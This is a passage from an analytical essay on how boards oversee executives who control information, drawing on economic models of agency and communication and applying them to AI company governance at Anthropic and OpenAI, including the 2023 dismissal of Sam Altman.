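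Accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Tyco then led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. According to Lorsch, the act gave audit committees clear responsibility for hiring and overseeing the outside auditors and required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq later required most of the new boardroom practices. The New York exchange also required governance and pay committees to consist entirely of independent directors. These exchange rules apply only to listed companies, so a private AI company does not have to follow them.

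Independent directors are not enough to prevent scandals. Enron, WorldCom and Tyco all had a majority of them, as well as the main board committees. Enron's board knew about the problematic transactions and approved them, and its audit committee ignored a warning from the auditors because it trusted management. Tyco's board did not know about questionable payments to one of its supposedly independent directors until another director spotted them in a footnote to the annual report. Better access to information would have helped Tyco's board much more than Enron's.

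Lorsch argues that the search for independent directors, those without ties to a company, produced boards with little experience of its business, and that before the 2008 financial crisis too few directors of financial institutions had deep financial experience. Such directors don't owe their seats to the chief executive, but they may need him to explain most of what they review.

Some independent directors do seem to restrain chief executives. Fogel and Ma measured independent directors' power by their business connections. Share prices fell significantly when a powerful independent director died suddenly, but not when other independent directors did. Companies with more powerful independent directors also made fewer acquisitions that destroyed value and held their chief executives more accountable. Fogel and Ma suggest that such directors get better information, or find it easier to challenge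 a chief executive and be believed. The kind of connections that protected managers in Benton's research may therefore also help directors challenge them.

Boards also dismiss chief executives, which suggests that directors are not mere pawns. Four of the eleven Israeli companies replaced their chief executive, or were in the process of doing so, during the year covered by the minutes. At least two of those departures could have looked voluntary to outsiders but were not. One involved the chief executive who had stopped reporting his operating figures. After many months the directors agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person, and some of them told him so. He found another job, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution. Public records probably undercount dismissals because some look like voluntary departures.

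But a board can have the power to dismiss a chief executive without controlling what he does in the meantime. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach conclude that once a board has chosen a chief executive, he will make the major decisions. This may work well enough at an ordinary company, where the board can watch the results for a year and then judge him. It works poorly for a decision that can't be undone, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model (the numbers needed to run it), because dismissing him afterwards would not get the weights back.

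### Telling a captured board from one that agrees

Voting records may not show whether management controls a board, because a captured board can vote the same way as one that agrees with management. Asking the directors may not help either. In an early look at a survey from about 2012, Lorsch found that directors were very comfortable with the information they received, but both well-informed directors and those unaware of what they were missing would say this.

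Observing directors at work is more promising. Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) describe an effective monitor as someone who asks for missing information, speaks up when they sense a problem, and speaks up again if the answer is inadequate. Two of the Israeli boards approved expensive early-retirement plans for large numbers of employees. The first did so almost at once, after the chief executive gave a total cost without explaining what it included. The second got a detailed breakdown, asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire instead, and waited until the next meeting for the answers. Both votes count as agreement with management, but only the second board had gathered enough information to decide whether to refuse.

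The best way to distinguish a captured board from one that agrees with management on the merits is to see how directors respond to evidence against a proposal. If they agree on the merits, such evidence should change at least some of their decisions, whereas a captured board will approve the plan anyway or accept that it is too late to change it. A researcher could look for cases in which directors raised a serious objection or received a damaging test result, and check whether the plan changed before the vote.

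Even this test can miss a strong board, because executives who expect a refusal may drop a bad plan before any director sees it. Management's earlier drafts would help reveal such changes. If executives added a month of safety testing to a launch plan because they expected the directors to insist on it, the board influenced the plan. If they instead kept the launch off the agenda to avoid that demand, they were bypassing the board, no matter how often it voted with them.

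## The case that executives prevail because information is costly

Even when a chief executive is honest and the board owes him nothing, he can end up making most of the decisions. Directors need time and skill to learn enough to disagree with him, and a director who has not looked into a question usually does best to follow someone who has. Economists have used mathematical models to work out when following the executive is sensible and the drawbacks of doing so.

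In these models, the executive is an agent, someone who acts on behalf of another party, the principal. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued that an agent with interests of his own always costs the principal something. The principal spends money watching the agent, and the agent spends money showing that he is trustworthy. Some loss remains because removing the last of it would cost more than it saved. Even an owner with complete legal control would therefore leave an executive some freedom.

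Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen, in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), distinguished managing decisions from controlling them. Managers propose projects and carry them out, while a board approves the proposals and monitors the results. This separation protects investors when managers bear little of the financial loss from a bad decision. But the managers who develop a proposal learn the most about it, so the board starts out knowing less than they do.

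### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models the consequences of that gap, using a board and its management as one example. The executive looks for a good project among several that seem identical at first. He has a probability e of learning what each project would bring, and the board, which does its own research, has a probability E of learning the same. If the board knows, it picks its favourite. If only the executive knows, he recommends his own favourite and the board accepts it, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. If neither knows, no project goes ahead.

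The executive's proposal therefore decides the matter with probability (1 − E)e. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.8, that probability is 0.64, compared with 0.2 for the board. The executive has real authority more than three times as often as the board, even though the board has all the formal authority. The board's right to decide changes the outcome only when both sides know enough to disagree, which has probability 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16.

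The board can raise E by working harder, but how much it gains from doing so depends on the executive. Let α be the share of its best possible benefit that the board can expect from the executive's favourite project. The gain from a little more research is proportional to 1 − αe. With e at 0.8, this is 0.6 if α is 0.5, but only 0.24 if α is 0.95. So a board has the least reason to do its own research when its executive is competent and nearly always proposes something it likes. Doing little research is sensible on average in that case, but it leaves directors badly prepared for when the executive is wrong.

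Research by the board also discourages the executive, because he gains less from finding a good project if the board may replace it with another. His incentive is proportional to 1 − E, so raising E from 0.2 to 0.6 halves his incentive. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases such as embezzlement, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong and more checking improves behaviour. A release decision can be of either kind. If a company has fixed in advance which test results rule out a launch, checking whether a model passed is unlikely to discourage initiative. Checking is more likely to do so when executives are deciding what to build.

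Several ordinary conditions give the executive more real authority. A board with many subjects to cover learns less about each, and a deadline leaves it less time to investigate. Rewarding the executive for results makes him search harder for information and gives the board less reason to check him. Having several overseers can also weaken checking, since each must do all the work of becoming informed but gets only part of the benefit. All of these conditions are likely at a fast-growing AI company with a launch date and a part-time board.

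Aghion and Tirole also suggest, without working it out formally, that an executive might delay submitting a project the board would dislike, so that the board has less time to overrule him. A late proposal would then deserve closer attention, though lateness alone wouldn't prove that the delay was deliberate.

In the model, the executive gains from sharing facts that would make the board's research easier only if the board's favourite project would give him a larger fraction of his best possible benefit than e. With e at 0.8, he keeps quiet unless the board's choice would be worth more than 80% as much to him as his own. If the board had given him the right to decide, he would not have this reason to keep quiet, because the board could not use the facts to overrule him.

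Some boards intervene, if necessary, only after executives have acted. In Aghion and Tirole's version, the board reverses a project only when the harm exceeds the cost of reversing it. This preserves much of the executive's initiative and protects the board against serious mistakes, but it works only if the project can be reversed. It would not suit the publication of a model's weights, which cannot be undone.

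### How much a biased report can convey

Directors often rely on a report that gives them more than a bare recommendation but less than full knowledge, from an executive who would like them to be a little bolder. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a better-informed speaker will reveal to a listener who then acts, when the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener cannot check it.

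Suppose a board must decide how widely to release a new AI model, on a scale from 0 (keep it inside the company) to 1 (offer it to everyone). The executive knows from the tests which point is best for the board. The board knows only that every point is equally likely to be the best one. Its loss is the square of the distance between the release it chooses and the best one. The executive's loss is calculated the same way, except that his preferred release is always 0.1 wider than the board's. This difference is his bias, b.

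If directors believed any number the executive gave them, he would add 0.1 to the true one. They would expect this and subtract 0.1, so he would add 0.2, and so on, until they could not believe any exact figure, though they could still believe a vague one. With this bias, the most informative report possible uses only two messages: "go carefully" means that the best release is below 0.3, and "go wide" means that it is above 0.3. The board responds by choosing the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for the first message and 0.65 for the second.

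The executive has no reason to lie about which range the best release falls in. If the best release is exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is halfway between the board's two responses, 0.15 and 0.65, so he has no preference between them. If the best release is lower, what he wants is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he prefers to say "go carefully".

If the board chooses the middle of a range of length L, its average squared error is L²/12. The best release falls in the lower range with probability 0.3 and in the upper range with probability 0.7, so the board's expected loss is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.031. With no report, the board would choose 0.5 and its expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The report therefore removes almost two-thirds of the loss, even though the speaker is biased and nobody can check him.

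The favourable message is also much vaguer than the unfavourable one. "Go wide" covers 70% of the scale, so directors learn less from it than from "go carefully", although both are true. A board that hears only that tests support a broad release learns little about how strongly they support it.

The vagueness also hurts the executive. His expected loss is about 0.041 under the two-message report, but would be only 0.01 if directors could read the results themselves. An executive with a modest bias should therefore welcome a trustworthy check on his reports, unless he has something else to lose from it, such as control.

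The report becomes less informative as the executive's bias, b, grows. The dividing point between the two messages is 0.5 − 2b, which reaches zero when b is 0.25. Above that, the executive would say "go wide" whatever the tests had found, so directors would learn nothing from it. Even below 0.25, communication can fail if directors already ignore his reports, since he then has no reason to make them informative.

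### Why a board might hand over the decision

The board in this example would do better to let the executive decide than to rely on his report. He would make every release 0.1 too wide, at a loss of 0.1², or 0.01, which is less than a third of the loss from relying on his report. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a principal does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to ask him for information, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

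The same calculation for other levels of bias gives these losses for the board:

| Executive's bias | Messages in the most informative report | Board's loss if it decides on the report | Board's loss if the executive decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1 (uninformative) | 0.083 | 0.09 |

Delegation stops paying when the bias reaches about 0.29. Beyond that, the executive's decision is worse for the board than its own uninformed guess.

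If directors could learn the test results directly, their loss would be zero. The value of that knowledge depends on what they would otherwise do. Suppose the worst possible mistake, offering a model to everyone when it should have stayed inside the company, costs $1 billion. With a bias of 0.1, direct knowledge is worth about $31 million to a board that would otherwise rely on the executive's report, but only $10 million to one that would otherwise delegate. A board that trusts its executive may therefore reasonably decline to pay for independent information.

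This conclusion depends heavily on the bias being steady. The loss from delegating is the square of the bias, so rare large conflicts matter more than frequent small ones. If the bias is 0.1 nine times out of ten and 0.9 the tenth time, the average loss is 0.09, slightly more than the loss from guessing. An executive who shares the board's priorities on nearly every release, but not when a competitor is about to launch, could have this kind of bias. Directors who judged him by his usual behaviour would trust him too much.

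Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off than delegating outright, unless the conflict is extreme. An executive who fears a refusal has reason to shape his proposals to get past the board, so they reflect less of what he knows. This result is awkward for supporters of oversight, but mission entities are meant to guard against extreme conflicts between profit and purpose.

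A board that keeps the decision on a launch may also give executives a reason to commission tests they would otherwise skip. In Dessein's setting the agent already has his information, whereas executives at an AI company choose which tests to run. Deimen and Szalay (2017) examined an expert who chooses what to learn. If he will make the decision himself, he finds out only which action suits him best. If he has to persuade someone else, that person will discount advice based on such research, so in some cases he studies what is equally useful to both of them. Asking for his advice then works better than delegating the decision to him.

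### Boards that are friendly on purpose

Monitoring can reduce what a board learns from the chief executive. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) start from the fact that directors both advise and monitor him. To get good advice, he must tell them what he knows, but better-informed directors also interfere more. A more independent board monitors him more closely, so he may tell it less.

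In Adams and Ferreira's working paper (2005), the chief executive always knows which set of projects is worth investigating, but the board sometimes doesn't. Directors have the expertise to find the best project in that set, but only if they know which set it is. The chief executive loses something he values whenever they take the choice away from him, partly because his subordinates may respect him less. Above a certain level of board independence, he stops telling directors which set to investigate, and they can then neither advise him nor choose well themselves.

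In the model, with a bias of 0.1 and a fully independent board, a chief executive who stays silent cuts his chance of losing control from about 4% to 1%, but loses the benefit of the board's advice. He gains from silence only if control is worth more than about 1.7 to him, on a scale where shareholders lose 1 from the worst possible choice of project. That threshold depends on the model's assumed cost of monitoring, so it can't be applied to a real company. But the model does show that an independent board need not silence a chief executive who cares more about results than about control.

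When he does care that much, shareholders may prefer a friendlier board that keeps him sharing information, and more so the more often he is the only person who has it. The model might therefore favor a friendlier board at an AI company whose directors depend almost entirely on its executives, but success in the model means shareholder value. People outside the company gain little from better strategic advice and may bear much of the harm from weak monitoring, so a mission entity should be more reluctant to accept weaker monitoring in return for better advice.

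Adams and Ferreira suggest separating the roles of adviser and supervisor, as countries with both a management board and a supervisory board do. The chief executive can then be open with his advisers, since they can't overrule him. That solves the problem of advice, but the supervisors still need a way to learn what the advisers know.

Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, found this kind of trade-off in company data. Where most independent directors served on at least two of the three main board committees, companies had less excess executive pay and less earnings manipulation, and changes of chief executive followed performance more closely. But the boards gave weaker strategic advice. This fits the theory but doesn't show that executives were withholding information, because directors with so much committee work may have had less time to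 advise.

Chief executives can also bargain for friendlier boards. In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998), the economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach modelled a board that judges a chief executive's ability from the company's results. After good results, a replacement would probably be worse, so he is in a strong position to negotiate for higher pay and for directors who will watch him less closely. Poor results weaken his position, so the board tends to become more independent.

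Michels saw a similar source of power in officials who were hard to replace, but here the directors are making a reasonable bargain. They keep an able executive partly by giving up independence. What they gave up may become clear only years later, when circumstances have changed and the board is no longer inclined to question him.

### What happened when companies had to add outside directors

Bargaining makes the effect of outside directors hard to measure. If companies in trouble appoint more of them, a simple comparison will link independent boards with poor performance, even if the new directors are helping. In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach warn that the results of many studies reflect how companies chose their directors as much as what the directors then did.

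The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave researchers a way around this problem, because it forced some companies to change their boards regardless of their performance. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas used these changes in *When are outside directors effective?* (2010) to estimate how outside directors affect performance. They found that adding outsiders improved performance where information about the company was easy to acquire and worsened it where information was hard to acquire.

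A rough draft of the study, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), describes the design and gives preliminary figures. The full sample covered 2,897 American companies from 1996 to 2005. In 2000, 36% did not yet have the fully independent audit committee that the act would require. Over the next five years, these companies increased the share of outsiders on their boards by about 11 percentage points more than the others did. The study used only this extra increase to estimate the effect.

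The study treated information about a company as costly when few stock analysts followed it, when their earnings forecasts were far off, or when those forecasts differed widely. It combined these three measures into an index.

The draft reports the effect of a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of outside directors between 2000 and 2005, or about one more outsider on a typical ten-member board. Where information about the company was easy to get, the rise increased return on assets by 2.9 percentage points and Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the book value of its assets, by 19%. Where information was hard to get, it lowered return on assets by 3.9 points and Q by 31%. Across all companies, there was no clear effect, apparently because the gains and losses cancelled out.

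The direction of these results supports the theory, but their size is hard to believe. The average company earned about 15% on its assets, so one extra outsider would have raised or lowered that return by a fifth or more. Among companies whose information was easy to get, an extra outsider came with stock returns 88 percentage points higher over the period. When the researchers compared changes in boards and performance without using the new law, the effect on return on assets in that group was only about a sixth as large. They attribute the difference to the way companies normally choose their boards. It could also mean that the law affected these companies in ways other than through their directors.

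It is also uncertain whether the study applies to AI companies. Their technology is hard for outsiders to assess, which would put them in the group where outsiders struggle to get information, but analysts' forecasts only show how predictable earnings are. A company could have predictable revenue and a model whose dangers nobody outside understands. Profit is also the wrong measure of success for a director whose job is to delay a profitable but unsafe release. The study gives a reason to worry about outsiders who lack information, but no reason to think insiders would protect the public better.

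Companies can also change how hard it is to get information about them. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* examined companies that had to make their boards more independent and found that the information gap between the company and outsiders changed afterwards, which suggests that companies can adjust their transparency to suit a new board. If so, a board's ignorance is partly the company's choice, which is hopeful for anyone designing oversight.

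### When executives lose the advantage

In Crawford and Sobel's model, people can lie without penalty and nobody can check what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts such models with others in which people may withhold information but cannot lie. Executives are usually somewhere between the two, since they can lie, but directors can dismiss them and a court may punish them if they are caught.

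Adding a penalty for exaggeration to the release example shows how much it might help. Suppose the penalty is k times the square of the exaggeration. An executive with bias b then exaggerates by b/k. If his bias is 0.1 and k is 2, he reports every figure 0.05 too high, and directors who know this can subtract 0.05 to recover the true figure. In practice, they would have to know his bias and how much he fears the penalty. The reporting scale must also extend above the highest true result. If the highest grade is "safe", the executive can give it both to results that deserve it and to results slightly below.

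Penalties work only on statements that can be proven false. An executive who says "go wide" in the original example is telling the truth, so he could not be punished under a rule against lying. Directors gain more from such a rule if they insist on precise claims, such as how many attempts to defeat a model's safeguards succeeded.

A board can also ask someone other than the chief executive. Adams and Ferreira note that theorists have found conditions in which a listener can learn the whole truth even when lying carries no direct penalty, and some of that research looks at listeners with several informants. If the head of safety leans towards caution and the chief executive towards release, each has a reason to point out the other's exaggerations. But the board must hear from them separately, because if the safety head's report passes through the chief executive, the board may in effect have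 only one source.

A report that has passed through an executive is not always worse than one straight from the staff. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* models a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one. If the two officials have opposite biases, the senior's filtering can make the junior more willing to reveal what he knows, and for some degrees of conflict this works better for the minister than delegation. The benefit depends on the two biases offsetting each other, which directors would find hard to confirm without speaking to the staff.

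The executive loses much more of his advantage when evidence is verifiable. Suppose he can hide test results but not fake them, and directors know he has them. If directors treated silence as an average result, every executive with a better result would show it. Directors would then conclude that silence meant a below-average result, which would give the best of the remaining executives a reason to show theirs. This repeats until directors take silence to mean the worst possible result, and an executive gains nothing by hiding any other.

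This fails when directors don't know whether a result exists. Adams and Ferreira point out that a board could in principle punish a chief executive for withholding information, but part-time directors may not know what to ask for. Punishing silence may also be unwise if the executive might honestly have nothing to report. A board can address this by agreeing on a list of tests before testing begins, so that directors notice if a result is missing. Internal auditors and embedded assessors (outside evaluators with continuing access inside a company) could make it easier for directors to find out what happened by confirming which tests took place and whether the summary matches the records.

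Even an uninformed board can use its right to refuse. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, such a board approves whatever the executive recommends because the executive's preferred project benefits the board on average. That assumption can fail for a dangerous technology. If a release has a 95% chance of bringing a benefit of 1 and a 5% chance of doing damage of 30, the average result is a loss of 0.55, and a board that knows nothing more should refuse it.

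Aghion and Tirole mention a version of this in a footnote. If some projects would harm the principal and the agent's evidence is verifiable, the principal can withhold approval until the agent shows that his proposal is not one of them. The executive then has to produce the evidence, and the board needs only enough expertise to check it and the willingness to let a launch date pass while it waits.

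## The case for executive control of information

In the economic models, information that only the executive has is a problem for the board. Defenders of executive control worry less about this because they think most executives want their companies to do well, and that sharing sensitive information or dividing authority can do more damage than trusting the executive.

### Executives as stewards

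In 1991 the management scholars Lex Donaldson and James Davis set out stewardship theory as an alternative to agency theory, which assumes that executives have interests of their own. A steward identifies with the company and takes satisfaction in running it well, so he needs less supervision. A board that keeps second-guessing him slows him down and leaves his staff unsure whose orders to follow. On this view, directors do most good by advising and supporting him, and they can usually trust him to tell them what they need to know.

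Donaldson and Davis applied the theory to whether a chief executive should also chair the board. Agency theory recommends a separate chair to protect shareholders, but they expected shareholders to do better with one person in both posts. Their comparison of companies gave some support to this prediction and none to agency theory. In the same year, however, Paula Rechner and Dan Dalton reported that large American companies with separate chairs had performed better over six years. In 1998, Dalton and colleagues pooled 31 studies and found little evidence that the choice affected financial performance.

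Such comparisons can also mislead, because a chief executive with good results can bargain to chair the board as well. A separate chair does not guarantee a strong board either, as the Israeli companies showed. All these studies measured financial performance, which is weak evidence of how well a company handles dangerous technology.

Later, more modest versions of stewardship theory hold that only some executives will be stewards, depending on their psychology and the company's circumstances. A board then has to find out whether its own executive is one, and it can't do that from papers the executive selected.

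### Speed, expertise and secrecy

The practical arguments for executive control hold even if executives are no more loyal than other people. Suppose a security team discovers on a Saturday night that an intruder is copying a model's weights. Someone has to cut off access within minutes, which may mean shutting down a product customers rely on. A board whose members have other jobs can't make that decision in time.

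Putting one person in charge also makes it clear who is responsible. If the chief executive, a safety committee and a trust must all agree to a launch, each can later blame the others for a bad one.

Part-time directors may also misread what they see. Suppose a model broke into a simulated company network in 3 of 100 test attempts. That may be alarming if the testers gave it ten minutes per attempt, but much less so if they had switched off its safeguards and given it hints. A director who doesn't know how much these conditions matter could demand a pointless delay, or be reassured by a low score on a badly run test. An executive who condenses a forty-page report into one page may therefore be helping the directors understand it.

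Security is probably the strongest argument for executive control of information. Some information is dangerous, such as a list of software flaws that a model has found and nobody has fixed. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model that The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* describes as particularly powerful for cybersecurity. A full account of what such a model can do might be useful to attackers, and each additional reader gives them another laptop and email account to target.

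American law protects trade secrets only if their owner takes reasonable measures to keep them secret. An outside director may also work for a customer or invest in a competitor, and she can't forget a training method once she has read about it.

### The failure at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter argue that the guardians of a mission can do too much with their power, though they also accept the more common worry that mission entities will give in to investors and executives. Nobody can write a contract that rewards guardians for benefiting society, because the goal is too open-ended. If investors can't replace them either, little stops them from making a disastrous mistake.

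The main example is the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two sides agreed on a board of eleven. Unilever filled two seats, and the other nine belonged to independent directors who chose their own successors. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably considered harmful to the brand's integrity.

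Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever kept their disputes private for about twenty years. By the board's account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected. Then, in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of the business that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The board wanted to end sales in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders, and went ahead over Unilever's objections.

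Even the announcement showed how badly the two sides had divided their authority. The chief executive had a sentence added against the board's wishes, promising that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The website staff answered to him, so the directors gave NBC their own statement, saying that the published one did not reflect their position. This is a very good example for those who think a company needs one person in charge.

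At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the Israeli licensee sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring to him everything he needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories for as long as he liked, so the directors' attempt to stop those sales made them permanent. The board then sued Unilever twice. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands into a new company, which imposed a term limit that removed the board's chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the new owner's code of conduct.

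Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the guardians both harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The evidence that they harmed investors is the weaker of the two. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results then, and the headline of the news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributed it to commodity prices. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive resigned, which the headline of another report they cite links to a "GSK debacle" and the arrival of an activist investor. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

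The case is a reason to limit what guardians can do on their own, but a poor reason to limit what they know, since nothing in the paper's account suggests that the directors did damage because they had seen too much. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may not have understood the limits of their power, or may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. Better information would have helped with the first problem but not the second.

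### An override for investors

Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's attempt to dismiss its chief executive in 2023 as a second case of double trouble, and they think its structure still allows a third. The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors and appoint the operating company's whole board. The operating company's charter requires its directors to ignore investors' interests on safety and security matters. Other stockholders can remove up to a third of the operating company's directors in a year, but only with two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation, and the Foundation can then choose their replacements.

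Anthropic's trust has a weaker position. It chooses four of seven directors, and some decisions may need wider support on the board. Stockholders can also abolish the trust by a supermajority vote, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". Anthropic had not disclosed the size of the supermajority required. Fried and Reiter expect that stockholders would seldom have to use this power, because the threat alone would discourage directors from acting unreasonably.

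Fried and Reiter acknowledge that trustees who can lose their positions are more likely to let profit come before safety. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026) draws the same point from their paper. They write that a kill switch would "substantially degrade guardians' ability to protect society", and they don't claim to know whether society would be better off if OpenAI's guardians were easier to remove. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can achieve much while competitors without guardians can take up projects that those companies abandon.

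Supporters of the investor override respond to the worry about safety by arguing that investors would be unlikely to remove the guardians when humanity really was at risk. But investors would have to recognise such a moment. As stockholders, they can inspect very few records, so most of what they heard about a dispute over a dangerous model would probably come from the executives who wanted to release it. The override works as intended only if investors also have a reliable source of information that is independent of those executives.

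The evidence for the argument is also thin. Only three companies have combined investors with guardians of this kind. Two of them failed, one after the arrangement had worked tolerably for twenty years. Two failures show that the danger is real, but they are too few to give a useful estimate of how often it will arise or how often a guardian without any override would prevent something worse.

### Founders as guardians of the mission

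Anthropic then changed who could override the trust. When it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) could still describe investors as having the final say. Under the later prospectus, Anthropic's seven co-founders get 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a new company, Founder LLC. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, says the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. If so, people the trust is supposed to oversee have much of the power to override it.

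Anthropic's case for executive control is close to stewardship theory. The Straits Times reports that the company's prospectus describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed united since. Anthropic points out that it chose not to build image and video generators, which would have made money, so it could use its computing power for research and safety. The co-founders have pledged 80% of their personal equity in the company to charity. Anthropic also warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests.

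The arrangement gives some protection against a single dominant leader. Each founder has one vote, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, so the others can outvote Dario Amodei, the chief executive. A founder who leaves the company or sells too many shares can lose that vote. The founders also work inside the company and know the technology, an advantage few outside directors have, so Amodei would find it hard to mislead them about a test result.

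But the founders are also colleagues, and several are senior executives with a stake in the same plans. Amodei's sister Daniela is both the company's president and the chair of its board, so the chair is not independent of management, even though the chief executive doesn't hold the post. Financial Express reports that the audit and pay committees consist entirely of independent directors, but the committee that nominates directors will not.

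These examples are some evidence of restraint, but Anthropic chose them itself, for a document meant to sell shares. Restricting Mythos Preview shows that its executives can hold back a powerful product, but not whether they should have held back others. Anthropic might have made its decision about image generators for ordinary business reasons, since it was short of computing power. The charity pledge weakens the founders' financial motive, but the charities will receive more if the share price rises, and founders can want to win for reasons other than money.

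Competition puts pressure on sincere founders too. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as describing a business plan built around AI systems that help improve AI systems, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without them. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic acknowledges that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders. The founders' interests could also differ from the public's, and an overseer would need good information to notice.

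### Who should choose what overseers see

The arguments for secrecy support having few readers and strict conditions on access, but they don't show that the chief executive should choose the readers or decide which pages a director may read. If he can withhold a test result because he thinks a director doesn't need it, he can limit how closely she checks his judgement of it. A board could instead agree on the rules in advance and have someone who doesn't report to him, such as an internal auditor, apply them.

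Giving directors confidential access would address much of the security concern. Directors already owe the company a duty of confidentiality, and they could read sensitive results in a secure room without taking copies. They also rarely need the most dangerous details. Suppose a model has found 200 software flaws and 30 remain unfixed. To judge a release, a director needs to know how serious those flaws are, whether ordinary users could get the model to find more, and whether the testers disagreed about its safeguards. She doesn't need the code that exploits the flaws, and no director needs a copy of the model's weights. The auditor could compare the full report with the directors' version to confirm that nothing else was left out.

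Foreign intelligence services might still target directors, and a director with ties to a competitor shouldn't see trade secrets that would help it. Both problems are reasons to choose directors more carefully, and to use a small committee whose members have few outside commitments rather than send everything to the full board. But if a company can't trust any of its directors with a safety result, secrecy won't solve the problem, since those directors can dismiss the chief executive.

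Access alone doesn't give part-time directors more time or skill, so the argument from expertise is stronger than the argument from security. An executive's explanation can be very valuable to them, but they can get it alongside the original results and ask the testers or an independent expert whether it is fair. This takes some staff and several hours of the directors' attention, which is little compared with what most launches require.

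The need for speed justifies acting without the board in some cases more than in others. An executive who suspects a serious danger should be able to shut down a model at once and inform the board the next day, because the company can usually turn it back on. But a company seldom faces an emergency that requires it to publish a model's weights before directors have seen the test results. Even when one person must decide, others can know the facts, and they need to know them to hold that person responsible, because otherwise they can't tell a bad decision from bad luck.

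A company could test whether executive control of information improves safety decisions by letting a few directors see the full results for every major release and record their views before hearing the executive's recommendation. Reviewers could later compare the views and recommendations with what happened, including safeguards that users broke and harm that testers had missed. The case for executive control would be stronger if the executive's judgement proved better and full access often led directors to change good decisions into bad ones. It would also be stronger if records showed that directors with access caused more leaks than employees with the same access.

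Serious accidents are rare, so such a comparison would need many releases and probably several companies. Careful executives may also be the most willing to share results, which would make openness look safer than it is. A company could reduce this problem by using a rule set beforehand to vary how much directors saw from one release to the next. It could use the full-access procedure for any release it couldn't reverse.

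## Did OpenAI's board lack information or lack power in November 2023?

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. They had complained that he withheld information from them, and better information might have let them act sooner or more convincingly. But they did act on what they knew, and their decision was reversed, which suggests that they lacked power, a problem that better information may not solve.

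Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) held three of the board's six seats. Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley held the other three as outside directors. On 16 November, the three outside directors and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

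Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, filed in 2024. Sutskever testified under oath in a pretrial deposition in October 2025, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Lying under oath is a crime, so this testimony deserves more weight than what the same people have said in interviews. Press accounts that rely on insiders deserve less weight, unless testimony or documents support them.

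### What directors say they were not told

Toner's best-known complaint is that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter, as she said in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). This is one of the weaker complaints, because OpenAI expected little of ChatGPT and developers could already use similar models, so Altman could honestly have thought of it as a minor release. The incident is better evidence about the board's procedures, since apparently no rule required anyone to tell directors before a new product reached the public.

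Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, is more serious. In the same interview, Toner said that Altman never told the board he owned the fund, even though he kept presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI said that putting the fund in his name was the easiest way to start it quickly. The directors needed to know he owned it to judge for themselves whether he had a conflict of interest, though Altman may have thought there was nothing to disclose if he expected no profit from the fund.

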